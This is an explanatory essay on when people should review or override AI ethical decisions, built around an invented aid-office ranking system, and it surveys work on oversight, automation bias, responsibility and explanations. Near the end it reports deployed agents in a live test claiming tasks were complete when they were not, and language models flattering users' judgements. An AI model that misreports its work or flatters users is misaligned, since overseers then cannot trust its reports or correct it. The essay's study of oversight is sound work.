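# Human oversight of ethical decisions made by AI: when people should review or override them, and how explanations help

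## What it means for a person to oversee a machine's ethical decision

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to correct or stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they put computers in charge of chemical plants and aircraft. It has since moved into public life, because welfare offices, hospitals, courts and lenders use software to rank and select people, and because lawmakers, notably in the European Union, have begun to require that a person supervise the riskier systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary paper, offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or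 less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and give them a place in its procedures, so a clerk who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer.

An ethical decision determines who gets help, who bears harm, or whom an institution restricts or refuses. A formula with two thresholds makes ethical decisions if it determines who gets a hospital bed, even though it doesn't reason about right and wrong.

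The running example is an imaginary aid office. A city pays emergency grants to households that cannot cover rent or food. A thousand households apply each month, and the budget covers seven hundred. A system reads each application alongside tax and benefit records, estimates how strong the household's claim is, ranks all thousand, and proposes refusing the bottom three hundred. Caseworkers review the proposals. The elected council set the scheme's aims and answers to the public for it.

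### Errors of fact and disagreements over values

Two of the proposed refusals are wrong, for different reasons. A mother of two lost her job in March, but the system's latest wage record for her is from February, so it ranks her as if she still had a salary. This is a factual error, meaning that the machine predicts or perceives something wrongly. In the other case, the system has correct records for a retired couple. The couple ranks low because the designers set the system to favour households that could recover with a single grant, and a couple on a small fixed pension will need help again next winter. The council, however, meant the money for those in the worst hardship. This is a value disagreement, meaning that the machine has the facts right but weighs interests in a way that the people responsible reject.

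A reviewer does a different job in each case. For the mother, the caseworker needs evidence, which a phone call or a dismissal letter will supply. The correct answer does not depend on who checks. The couple's file contains no mistakes, so the caseworker has to know what the ranking favours and compare that with what the council would accept, which may differ from the caseworker's own sympathies. Gaube and colleagues likewise list detecting inaccurate outputs and making judgements about justice and fairness as separate parts of oversight.

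The remedies differ too. Correcting the mother's record resolves her case. But if a caseworker moves the retired couple up the list, another couple in the same position may still be refused because a different caseworker handled their file. A lasting fix requires changing the ranking rule. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and then adjust or retrain the system. Reviewing a month of files together might reveal a bias against pensioners that no single file would show.

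Settling a disagreement about values requires the authority to do so. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government agencies, argues that trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation, which a technical system cannot supply however capable it is. It warns of "values laundering", where a political choice passes for a neutral calculation. It also holds that systems truly aligned with the public good would need less oversight. These positions are compatible only if aligning a system with the public good counts as a form of authorisation, which many people would deny.

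It can be hard to tell a factual error from a disagreement about values. Designers who measure need by income have already decided that debt and illness count for less, so a caseworker who finds a sick applicant near the bottom of the list could describe the fault either way. A rough test is to imagine that every record and prediction is accurate. If the caseworker would still object, the objection is about values.

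### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The way the office has connected people to the system determines what a caseworker can do for either household. The usual terms refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in a case, computes and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person has acted on it, so no refusal letter leaves the aid office before a caseworker approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the letters go out at five o'clock unless a caseworker stops them. With the human out of the loop, the letters go out and nobody can intervene.

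Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop hides a causal difference. A person in the loop works like a gate, because no decision is made without their contribution, while a person on the loop works like a switch, able to redirect a process that runs anyway. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, places "the computer acts if the human approves" next to "the human has a limited time to veto", although the person's role changes in kind between them. If the caseworker is ill, households wait for an answer when the caseworker is in the loop, whereas three hundred refusals go out unread when the caseworker is on it. Waiting can also do harm, for example if the family faces eviction on Friday.

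Oversight on the loop can also happen at different times. A caseworker may watch the list live and stop a letter before it goes out. An auditor may read last month's refusals, too late to help those households but in time to change the next run. The council may also set limits beforehand, such as never refusing a household with an infant, and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux call this last kind anticipatory and expect it to matter most for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow.

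Institutions put a person in the loop partly to catch mistakes, and partly to give the public someone who will bear the consequences of mistakes and therefore has a reason to prevent them. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the second motive and questions the assumption that putting an expert in the loop solves the problem of regulation. Gaube and colleagues warn of a likely failure in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

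### Three set-ups in the aid office

Systems described as having a human in the loop vary a good deal in how much power that person has over the decision. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use ideas from the theory of computation to classify these systems by when and how often a person's input can change the result.

In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the machine. The supervisor of the aid office sees the month's list and can either release it or halt it. She cannot move the mother of two up the ranking, so she can only spare her a wrong refusal by holding up the other 999 households. Chiodo and colleagues expect the person to be the typical source of failure here, through tiredness, too much faith in the machine, or a lack of courage to halt something everyone is waiting for.

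In endpoint action, a person makes the final choice after the machine has finished its work. The caseworker opens a file, sees the rank and the proposal, and decides whether to pay or refuse. The caseworker can now catch both wrong refusals, provided that the screen shows the date of the wage record and what the ranking favours. But oversight depends entirely on that one decision, and an unclear screen or a quota of files per hour can undermine it. Endpoint action can also turn into trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues cite the European Court of Justice's 2023 case on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, in which a lender relied heavily on the agency's score. As they read it, this had happened there, because the lender's staff seemed to make the final choice but looked only at the score.

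Involved interaction is a repeated exchange with no length fixed in advance. The system might ask the caseworker whether the mother's income has changed since February, recompute, and then ask whether a coming eviction should count for more than medical debt. Each answer changes what the system does next. A fixed questionnaire does not qualify, because in principle the designer could replace it with one long menu at the end. Chiodo and colleagues admit that this equivalence is only formal, since twenty yes-or-no questions correspond to a menu of more than a million options, which no person could use.

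They recommend that the law require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and ideally involved interaction, since a person who contributes early and often has more chances to spot a problem and bring in human values. The drawback is that nobody may be able to reconstruct afterwards whose contribution led to a refusal, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. They support the recommendation with definitions and a few accident histories. They did not measure whether involved reviewers make better decisions, and they acknowledge that long exchanges cause fatigue and can hide superficial engagement. Checking whether a different answer from the person would have changed the outcome is more useful than counting the questions a system asks, since software can collect an answer and then ignore it.

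The two classifications differ. Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with being on the loop, while Baum and Laux place even a routine compulsory sign-off in the loop, because nothing happens without it. By their definition, a caseworker who must approve every refusal, and can block one but not change it, is in the loop. But they would not call her an overseer unless the office had prepared her to monitor and intervene, and she was in a position to do so. (Meaningful human control, a stricter standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, also requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its results be traceable to a person who understood it.) So it helps to ask, about any office, what happens if the reviewer does nothing and what the reviewer can change.

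### Why a reviewer with power may not use it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues define it as using automated cues in place of searching and thinking attentively. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, repeats their definition. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

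A commission error occurs when people follow an automated instruction without checking it, or against other information in front of them. For example, a caseworker signs the refusal the system proposes even though the mother's dismissal letter is in her file. An omission error occurs when people overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it. Suppose the system marks incomplete applications but misses one that lacks a page on disability costs. The caseworker used to read every file from the start and would have noticed the gap, but now looks for the mark and passes the file. Both errors can occur in a single everyday task, such as prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the prescribing software raised no alert and also acted on false alerts.

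These definitions assume evidence that could contradict the machine, such as a letter or a gauge. A disagreement about values may provide no such evidence, and long use of a system can weaken the standards a reviewer would need to notice the disagreement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose years with a warning system have changed their sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician relies on that changed sense even when overriding the system. Similarly, a caseworker might come to understand "need" as whatever the ranking measures.

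It is uncertain whether today's chatbots make matters worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. After two men allegedly carried firearms past AI scanners and a manual check into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, Chiodo and colleagues suggested that false alarms may have worn down the guards and made them lose faith in the scanner.

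In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators of industrial plants. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that could not be automated. Taking away the easy parts of the job can make the hard parts harder, even for a careful operator.

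Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when an alarm sounds, which is usually when the plant needs more skill than normal. Operators learn how the process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. She also cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

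Much of the same pattern would appear in the aid office. The system would decide the simple cases and leave the caseworker the files with contradictory records. She would no longer work daily through the ordinary files that taught her what an ordinary household looks like. Time pressure would be less of a problem, because a grant decision can usually wait a few hours. By contrast, in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, which Chiodo and colleagues recount, the operator had had nothing to do for 19 minutes, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

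Bainbridge asked how an operator can judge a computer's decisions if the organisation installed it because it decides better than the operator. At most, the person can ask, at some higher level, whether the decisions are "acceptable". This argument is strong against a caseworker who merely feels that the system has misjudged a family's prospects. It is weaker where she knows something that never reached the system, such as the lost job. It is weaker still against an objection on values, because the city did not buy the software for better judgement about what a council owes to pensioners. Bainbridge advised that where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if it then performs somewhat less well technically.

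### What the evidence has to answer

Whether oversight works in practice is partly an empirical question. If caseworkers at the aid office read a thousand files a month with equal care, the system would save them little time, so someone must choose which cases a person reviews. The system's own uncertainty may be a poor guide, because it can be confident while applying the wrong values. For the reviewed cases, the office would need to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's wrong choices that reviewers notice and correct, and the number of wrongful overrides, in which reviewers replace a sound choice with a worse one. It would also need to test whether explaining the ranking raises the catch rate or only makes caseworkers more comfortable signing. Some choices cannot wait for a reviewer. If the mother's landlord sets a midnight deadline and the office is closed, the system's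 inaction also determines what happens to her.

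## Arguments over when a person should have the last word

People give several reasons for letting a caseworker, instead of the ranking system, have the last word on a refusal. The caseworker may catch mistakes. The city may never have given the machine the right to decide whose need counts most. Someone should have to answer for a wrong refusal. Some people also think the office owes a family a decision made by a person, and others worry that people who stop making hard choices forget how to make them. Advocates often treat these reasons as one, but they would be affected differently if the machine became more accurate than the caseworker, or if the caseworker began signing without reading the files.

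### Catching mistakes

The hope that a person will catch mistakes rests on three premises. The machine makes mistakes, the reviewer notices some of them, and the reviewer repairs more decisions than she spoils. The last premise is easy to forget. Call *e* the share of the machine's choices that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of sound choices that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If every mistake does equal harm, review lowers the number of mistakes only when

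e × c > (1 − e) × w

In an invented example, a system makes proposals for a thousand households and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker who catches half of those errors corrects 25, but she also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 950 sound proposals, which adds 19 mistakes. The office ends up with 44 mistakes instead of 50. The city then buys a better system that gets only 10 households wrong. The same caseworker, working just as carefully, corrects 5 mistakes and adds about 20, so the office makes about 25 when the system alone would have made 10.

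Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in August 2026 that medicine is approaching this point. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, he, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla list five tasks at which they think AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, adding a person to correct its errors will probably make results worse.

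Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Pairing people with AI improved results when people alone did better than AI alone, and worsened them when AI alone did better. They attribute part of the loss to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They say this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated consultations and that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI.

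Two of the four authors, Neal Khosla and his father Vinod, come from an investing family with a stake in the conclusion. Neal runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an equity firm with healthcare holdings, and that Baker-Butler is his research assistant. JAMA printed disclosures, but the oncologist Vinay Prasad complained in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that they included trivia, such as a fee for a hospital lecture, which can obscure the interests that matter. The essay is an opinion piece and reports no new experiment. These are good reasons to check the claim against evidence from people without a stake, but the inequality above holds regardless of who states it.

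Whether it applies depends on where the reviewer's advantage comes from. Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody hands it a tidy set of facts. He had pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, whose reply Wachter published, object that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, so that "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They cite instead a study of 461 real visits in which AI interviewed the patients and then made better treatment recommendations than physicians who had access to its advice. (Having access to advice is not the same as reading it, so the study says less about physicians who weigh the advice and then reject it.)

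The caseworker in the aid office can learn about the mother's lost job by telephoning her. The office could protect that advantage by letting caseworkers change a ranking only when they have evidence the system lacked, such as the dismissal letter, and not on a hunch. But caseworkers would lose much of the advantage if the system telephoned applicants itself. This argument for a human decision depends more than any other on the current state of the technology.

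### Deciding whose need counts most

The argument from authority builds on the point that trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation. Its premises are that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh lasting hardship against the chance of recovery, and that skill at prediction gives no one the right to decide for the people who must live with the decision. A more accurate machine therefore does not weaken the argument.

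However, the argument supports the authority of the elected council, and it is less clear that it supports the authority of individual caseworkers. If caseworkers follow their own sympathies, the decision depends on who opens the file, which voters have not approved.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, draws a similar conclusion about war in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but provides little other information. Any rule for responding to white vans has to trade missed attackers against dead civilians. Santoro argues that this balance should be set before the operation, through doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, because operators under fire cannot set it consistently. In his view, people should exercise their judgement mainly when they design the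 system and set its thresholds, and operators should watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing instead of reconsidering each target.

Santoro considers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for rules written in advance. He replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a lone operator under stress is unlikely to do better. This is persuasive under the conditions he specifies, where the operator knows no more than the system and has seconds to act. A caseworker usually has hours to decide and can phone people. Instead of choosing between the machine's answer and her own, she can also refer the question to the people with the authority to answer it. When she reaches the retired couple, she can tell the council that the ranking puts pensioners last and ask whether it meant that.

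The council can still be in charge when the caseworker only signs, provided that it chose the system's priorities and knows how they affect pensioners. Her signature does not put the council in charge if a software supplier chose those priorities and no councillor ever looked at them.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they could control and could have known about. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could predict or prevent, so when it does harm there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible. Giving a person the final decision looks like an easy way to fill this gap.

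Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard, meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Tracking requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

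If the council votes to put lasting hardship first and next month's ranking comes out the same as before, the system is not tracking the council's reasons, however many caseworkers approve the ranking. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio pointed out that a system may track some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly while failing to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. They call the immediate reasons proximal and the broader plans and values distal. The aid system tracks the proximal reasons, since it responds correctly to every figure in the couple's file, but it misses a distal one, the purpose of the scheme.

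Tracking alone does not establish who is responsible. Herman Veluwenkamp notes that some moral reasons apply to everyone, so a system that responds to them is not responding to any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons that matter belong to roles. For example, a supervisor has a duty to her students and a council to the people its scheme is for, so the role identifies whose reasons the system should follow. Their account therefore applies only where someone occupies such a role.

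Neither condition requires a person to approve every case, and approving every case may not meet either one. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents in automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, the aid office might allow two minutes per file, and a caseworker might sign the mother's refusal. If a newspaper takes up the story, it can easily identify the caseworker from the letter, but the manager who set the two-minute limit and the supplier whose software used February's wages are harder to find. Such a signature is worse than none, because it lets people stop looking for the cause too early.

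Answers are still needed when a machine is more accurate, because the few households it fails will want to know why. Baum and colleagues distinguish having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it, following an account by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors. Kiener's "strict moral answerability" means that a person owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. The head of the aid office might justify the ranking, or she might admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse, such as that the supplier had concealed how the ranking weighed income. Blaming her is appropriate only if she can do neither.

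The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. Someone who could take precautions against a type of harm had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if she could not have foreseen the particular case. On this view, someone must explain to the mother what happened. But the view leaves open who should compensate her, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, and it won't satisfy anyone who thinks responsibility means that somebody deserves punishment.

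### What a reviewer needs

Elish's point raises the question of what a reviewer needs to be more than a target for blame. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

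Causal power is the power "to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Caseworkers have a pseudo-option if they can click "object" but nobody reads the objections. Halting the whole month's list to save one family is a real option, although an unattractive one.

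Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". Sterz and colleagues include knowledge of norms and of which effects are most desirable, so the caseworker needs to know the council's intentions as well as the facts in the file. She also needs to know what her intervention will do. The budget covers seven hundred grants, so moving one household up means another loses its grant, and a caseworker who sees one file at a time may never learn whose place the mother took.

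A person has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues say that she can lose it through severe sleep deprivation or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A caseworker on her two-hundredth file of the day may lack self-control even if she has full formal authority.

Overseers have fitting intentions when they aim to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. More ordinary conflicts arise when one person both makes the decisions and checks them for fairness. A caseworker whose pay depends on clearing files has a reason to agree with the machine. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can make them more attentive, but if they must write a report only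 when they override, some will let a bad decision stand to avoid writing one. An office could reduce that pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

A reviewer who merely signs off on decisions lacks at least one of these four things, and the account helps an office find out which. It is less useful for predicting whether review will reduce harm. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the standard can vary with the setting. An honest, alert and well-informed caseworker could still be wrong more often than the machine, and deciding whether her knowledge is "sufficient" would still require evidence on whether her review reduces harm.

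Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that people keep discretion over the machine's output, and some require the oversight to be meaningful. Green argues that people often cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies protect flawed systems from criticism, because a government can point to the human reviewer when somebody questions the software.

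Green proposes institutional oversight in place of reliance on individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and the public would then review that case. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human overseers as mixed and cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors. The two positions are partly compatible. Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, and Sterz and colleagues' conditions could serve as a list of what it has to demonstrate. Under Green's approach, if the aid office could not show that its caseworkers catch mistakes, it could not cite them as a safeguard and might have to do without the system.

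### What the office owes a family

Another argument for having a person decide is that the office owes the family the attention of someone who can understand what they say and change her mind because of it. A family that is refused money is also being told that an institution has considered their situation and found it less pressing than other people's. On this view, greater accuracy does not meet the obligation, and neither does a reviewer who merely signs the decision. She also slightly misleads the family, because the letter suggests that somebody considered their case.

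It is less clear whether the office owes the family a decision made by a person or only a response from one. Baum and colleagues defend the second view. Using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights, they argue that certain affected people have the power to oblige the responsible person to respond. Those people keep this power even if nobody can reconstruct what the machine weighed. A family could use it after a machine had made the decision, as long as the person who hears them can reopen the case.

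The claim that people are owed a human decision also assumes that letting a machine weigh their need wrongs them, even when the result is right and someone explains it well. Many people feel this, but acting on it can lead to more mistakes. In the invented numbers above, human review with the better system produces 25 mistakes instead of 10, so several households would lose out in order for all of them to have a human judge.

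Medicine has a version of this dispute. Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association insists in a new framework that doctors remain central to patient care. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, conceded that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but said that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Wachter likewise thinks that Emanuel and Baker-Butler's JAMA article neglects what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and treatment. The two sides argued over an analogy with a doorman, who does more for a building than open the door, so an owner who installs an automatic door may find out too late what else has been lost. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that keeping doormen does not cause deaths, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year.

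Prasad helps separate patients' need for human contact from the question of who should choose their treatment, which both sides tend to combine. He accepts that patients need human contact but doubts that it has to come from a board-certified oncologist. A nurse could sit with the patient while a machine chooses the treatment. If he is right, the need for human contact is a reason to keep people in medicine but a weak reason to give a person the final say over a prescription. It is a stronger reason when the best treatment depends on the patient's own wishes, because drawing out those wishes is then part of making the choice.

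### Keeping moral judgement in practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn moral skill, like other skills, through practice, by repeatedly weighing competing claims and living with the results. If machines do the weighing, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. Bainbridge's plant operators lost the skill to run a plant, but Vallor's concern is wider because people also use moral judgement outside work, as parents and voters.

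There is little direct evidence that moral skill decays. The JAMA article cites a study of endoscopists whose proficiency declined after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy, but spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging what is fair. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) share Vallor's view that virtues grow through habit, and designed exercises to build them. They ran three pilots in 2024, with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students. Participants considered an AI application, wrote down the risk that seemed most serious to them and a recommendation for addressing it, and then read these aloud without commenting. Each then chose someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant. The pilots explored whether such exercises are workable and did not measure whether moral skill fades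 without them.

Emanuel and his co-authors use deskilling to support the opposite conclusion. If physicians lose skill by relying on AI, the gap between them and the machine will widen, and their corrections will become less useful. Vallor's argument still works only if people need moral skill for something the machine has not taken over. The argument from authority gives reason to think they do, since councillors have to choose the aims of the aid scheme and caseworkers have to recognise when the ranking serves some other aim.

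Caseworkers need regular practice, but they don't need the last word on every file to get it. They could decide fifty files a month without seeing the system's ranking, then discuss the cases where they and the system disagree. Signing three hundred proposals would not give them that practice.

### Oversight around the decision and before it

Most of these arguments assume that one reviewer is judging one output. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop*, an opinion piece, that they leave out what makes a reviewer competent. She draws on research into professions to argue that expertise comes from interactions with other people, so professionals' capacity for oversight depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken these relationships. A precise-looking risk score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague for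 a second opinion, and Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did.

In the aid office, two caseworkers comparing files over lunch might notice the pattern against pensioners. They could learn from a developer which weighting produces it, and from the couple what a second winter without help would mean. Banks offers a theory and does not measure whether closer relationships help people catch more errors. Her account implies that an office that measures caseworkers by files per hour leaves them less time to learn how to oversee the system.

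Baum and colleagues work out what anticipatory oversight, in which people set the terms before the machine acts, would require. They focus on AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. If she approved every message, there would be little point in having the agent.

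They propose that she write what they call a normative agenda, which sets out why she is delegating, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it should hand a case back to her. After a period, she inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments she had never written down, such as the importance she attaches to supervising students. Unlike a list of fixed rules, the agenda allows one consideration to override another. For instance, she may let the agent decline journalists she does not know, then find that one of them is an old collaborator.

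A similar arrangement in the aid office would handle the two households at different points. A trigger for wage records more than a month old would send the mother's file to a caseworker before a letter went out. The retired couple's records are correct, so no trigger of that kind would catch their case, and it would depend on the later inspection.

The scheme also assigns responsibility. If the person in charge wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the results, she owes an explanation for any remaining harm but is not to blame for it. If she was careless, she is at fault. If the agent ignored a sound agenda because the provider built the agent badly, the provider must answer for the harm. Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

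The account has limits, several of which Baum and colleagues raise. Agendas and inspection records can end up being kept only to satisfy a regulator, with nobody reading them. Regular inspection takes time that an employer may not allow. The account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and does not yet extend to an institution such as a city council, where different people set the aims, run the office and read the logs. Baum and colleagues also accept that current technology may not be able to make agents follow an agenda reliably. They cite a live test of deployed agents that recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported tasks as complete when they were not. They conclude that if the mechanisms do not work well enough in a high-risk setting, the organisation should postpone the deployment and keep the standard of oversight as it is.

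## What an explanation must tell the reviewer

A caseworker has to work out why the system ranked a household where it did, whether she checks a refusal before the letter goes out or reads a month of refusals afterwards. How much she needs to know depends on what she is judging. She can judge a prediction that a household will fall behind on rent without knowing how the system made it, because the landlord's records will eventually show whether it was right, and after a few hundred predictions the office has a track record. But no later event will show whether the retired couple should have ranked above a younger family. To judge that choice, she has to know which considerations the system used and how much weight it gave each, and compare them with what the council wanted.

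### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the system scores households by adding up points (the numbers here are invented). A household gets one point for every 25 euros by which its monthly income falls short of basic costs, one for every 50 euros of rent arrears, and up to 30 for the chance that a single grant will be enough for it to recover financially. This month a household needs 50 points to get a grant. The retired couple have 30 for their shortfall, 12 for arrears and 2 for their chance of recovery, 44 in total. The office could explain the refusal to the caseworker in four ways.

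| Kind of explanation | What the caseworker would see |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Shortfall 30, arrears 12, chance of recovery 2. Total 44, needed 50. |
| Counterfactual | The couple would have received a grant if they had owed 300 euros more in rent. |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier pensioner households with small arrears, all refused. |
| Reason-giving explanation | For a grant: the pension does not cover rent and food. Against: the couple's income will not rise, and the ranking favours households that one grant can rescue. |

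Feature weights show how much each input contributed to the result. In a simple sum like this one, they are the calculation itself. For more complex models, designers usually estimate them afterwards with a separate technique. Feature weights help reviewers find factual errors, provided the screen also shows where each number came from. In the case of the mother who lost her job, a caseworker holding a dismissal letter from March would notice the line "shortfall 5, from February wages". In the couple's case, the 2 for recovery hints at the value disagreement, but the caseworker could easily take it as a fact about the couple and overlook that somebody decided to award points for recovery at all.

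A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the result. It can also help a reviewer find factual errors. If a counterfactual shows that the mother would have received a grant had her wage been 250 euros lower, a caseworker who knows that she now has no wage can see that the refusal is wrong. But many counterfactuals fit the same refusal, and the designer chooses which one to display. The couple would also have qualified with 8 points for recovery instead of 2. That version draws attention to the disputed priority, which the version about arrears hides. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a further criticism, that counterfactuals can treat fixed social categories as if a person could change them. For example, telling the couple that they would have qualified at the age of thirty is accurate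 but useless to them.

Similar past cases show whether the system is consistent. But if the same ranking produced the earlier refusals, they only show that it has treated pensioners this way for some time, and a caseworker might mistake them for precedent. A contrasting case would be more useful, such as a couple of thirty-year-olds with the same shortfall and arrears who received a grant. Someone also has to define "similar", which means deciding which facts about a household matter.

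The reason-giving explanation states the priority, so the caseworker can recognise it as the opposite of what the council meant. This makes it the best of the four at exposing disagreements about values. It is less reliable for factual errors, because "she has a regular salary" sounds more settled than "February's records show a salary". To catch both kinds of error, a caseworker needs dated facts as well as stated priorities. She also needs to know whether the council or the supplier set the priority.

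None of the four will include a consideration that the designers left out. If the system has no input for illness, illness will not appear among the reasons for or against, and the caseworker has to notice that it is missing herself.

### Responsibility and reasons

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) that closing the responsibility gap often takes a human in the loop who is directly responsible for particular decisions. They reason that people are responsible only for decisions they know enough about, so this overseer must have an explanation of the system's recommendation available. They consider explanations in terms of reasons especially suitable.

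They support this with a case in which a caseworker in the aid office thinks the couple should get a grant although the system ranks them low. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the system has information that she lacks, such as undeclared savings, or gives less weight to lasting hardship. She should probably give way in the first situation and object in the second. If she has to guess, it seems unfair to hold her responsible for guessing wrong. Schmidt, in *That wasn’t me!*, makes a similar point about recruiters. Recruiters who have an explanation and still follow the recommendation to turn an applicant away understand the moral significance of what they are doing, and others can hold them accountable for it.

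Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that people act as agents when they act for reasons they know and adopt as their own. A bank employee who approves a loan because the applicant can repay it is acting as an agent. An employee who approves it without knowing the reasons behind the AI's recommendation could only say that "the AI said so", and Brand and Nannini conclude that such a person has become an instrument of the system. They think this also matters to the applicant, because moral duties bind people who share the reasons for what they do and who could swap places, and the employee could one day apply for a loan but the machine could not.

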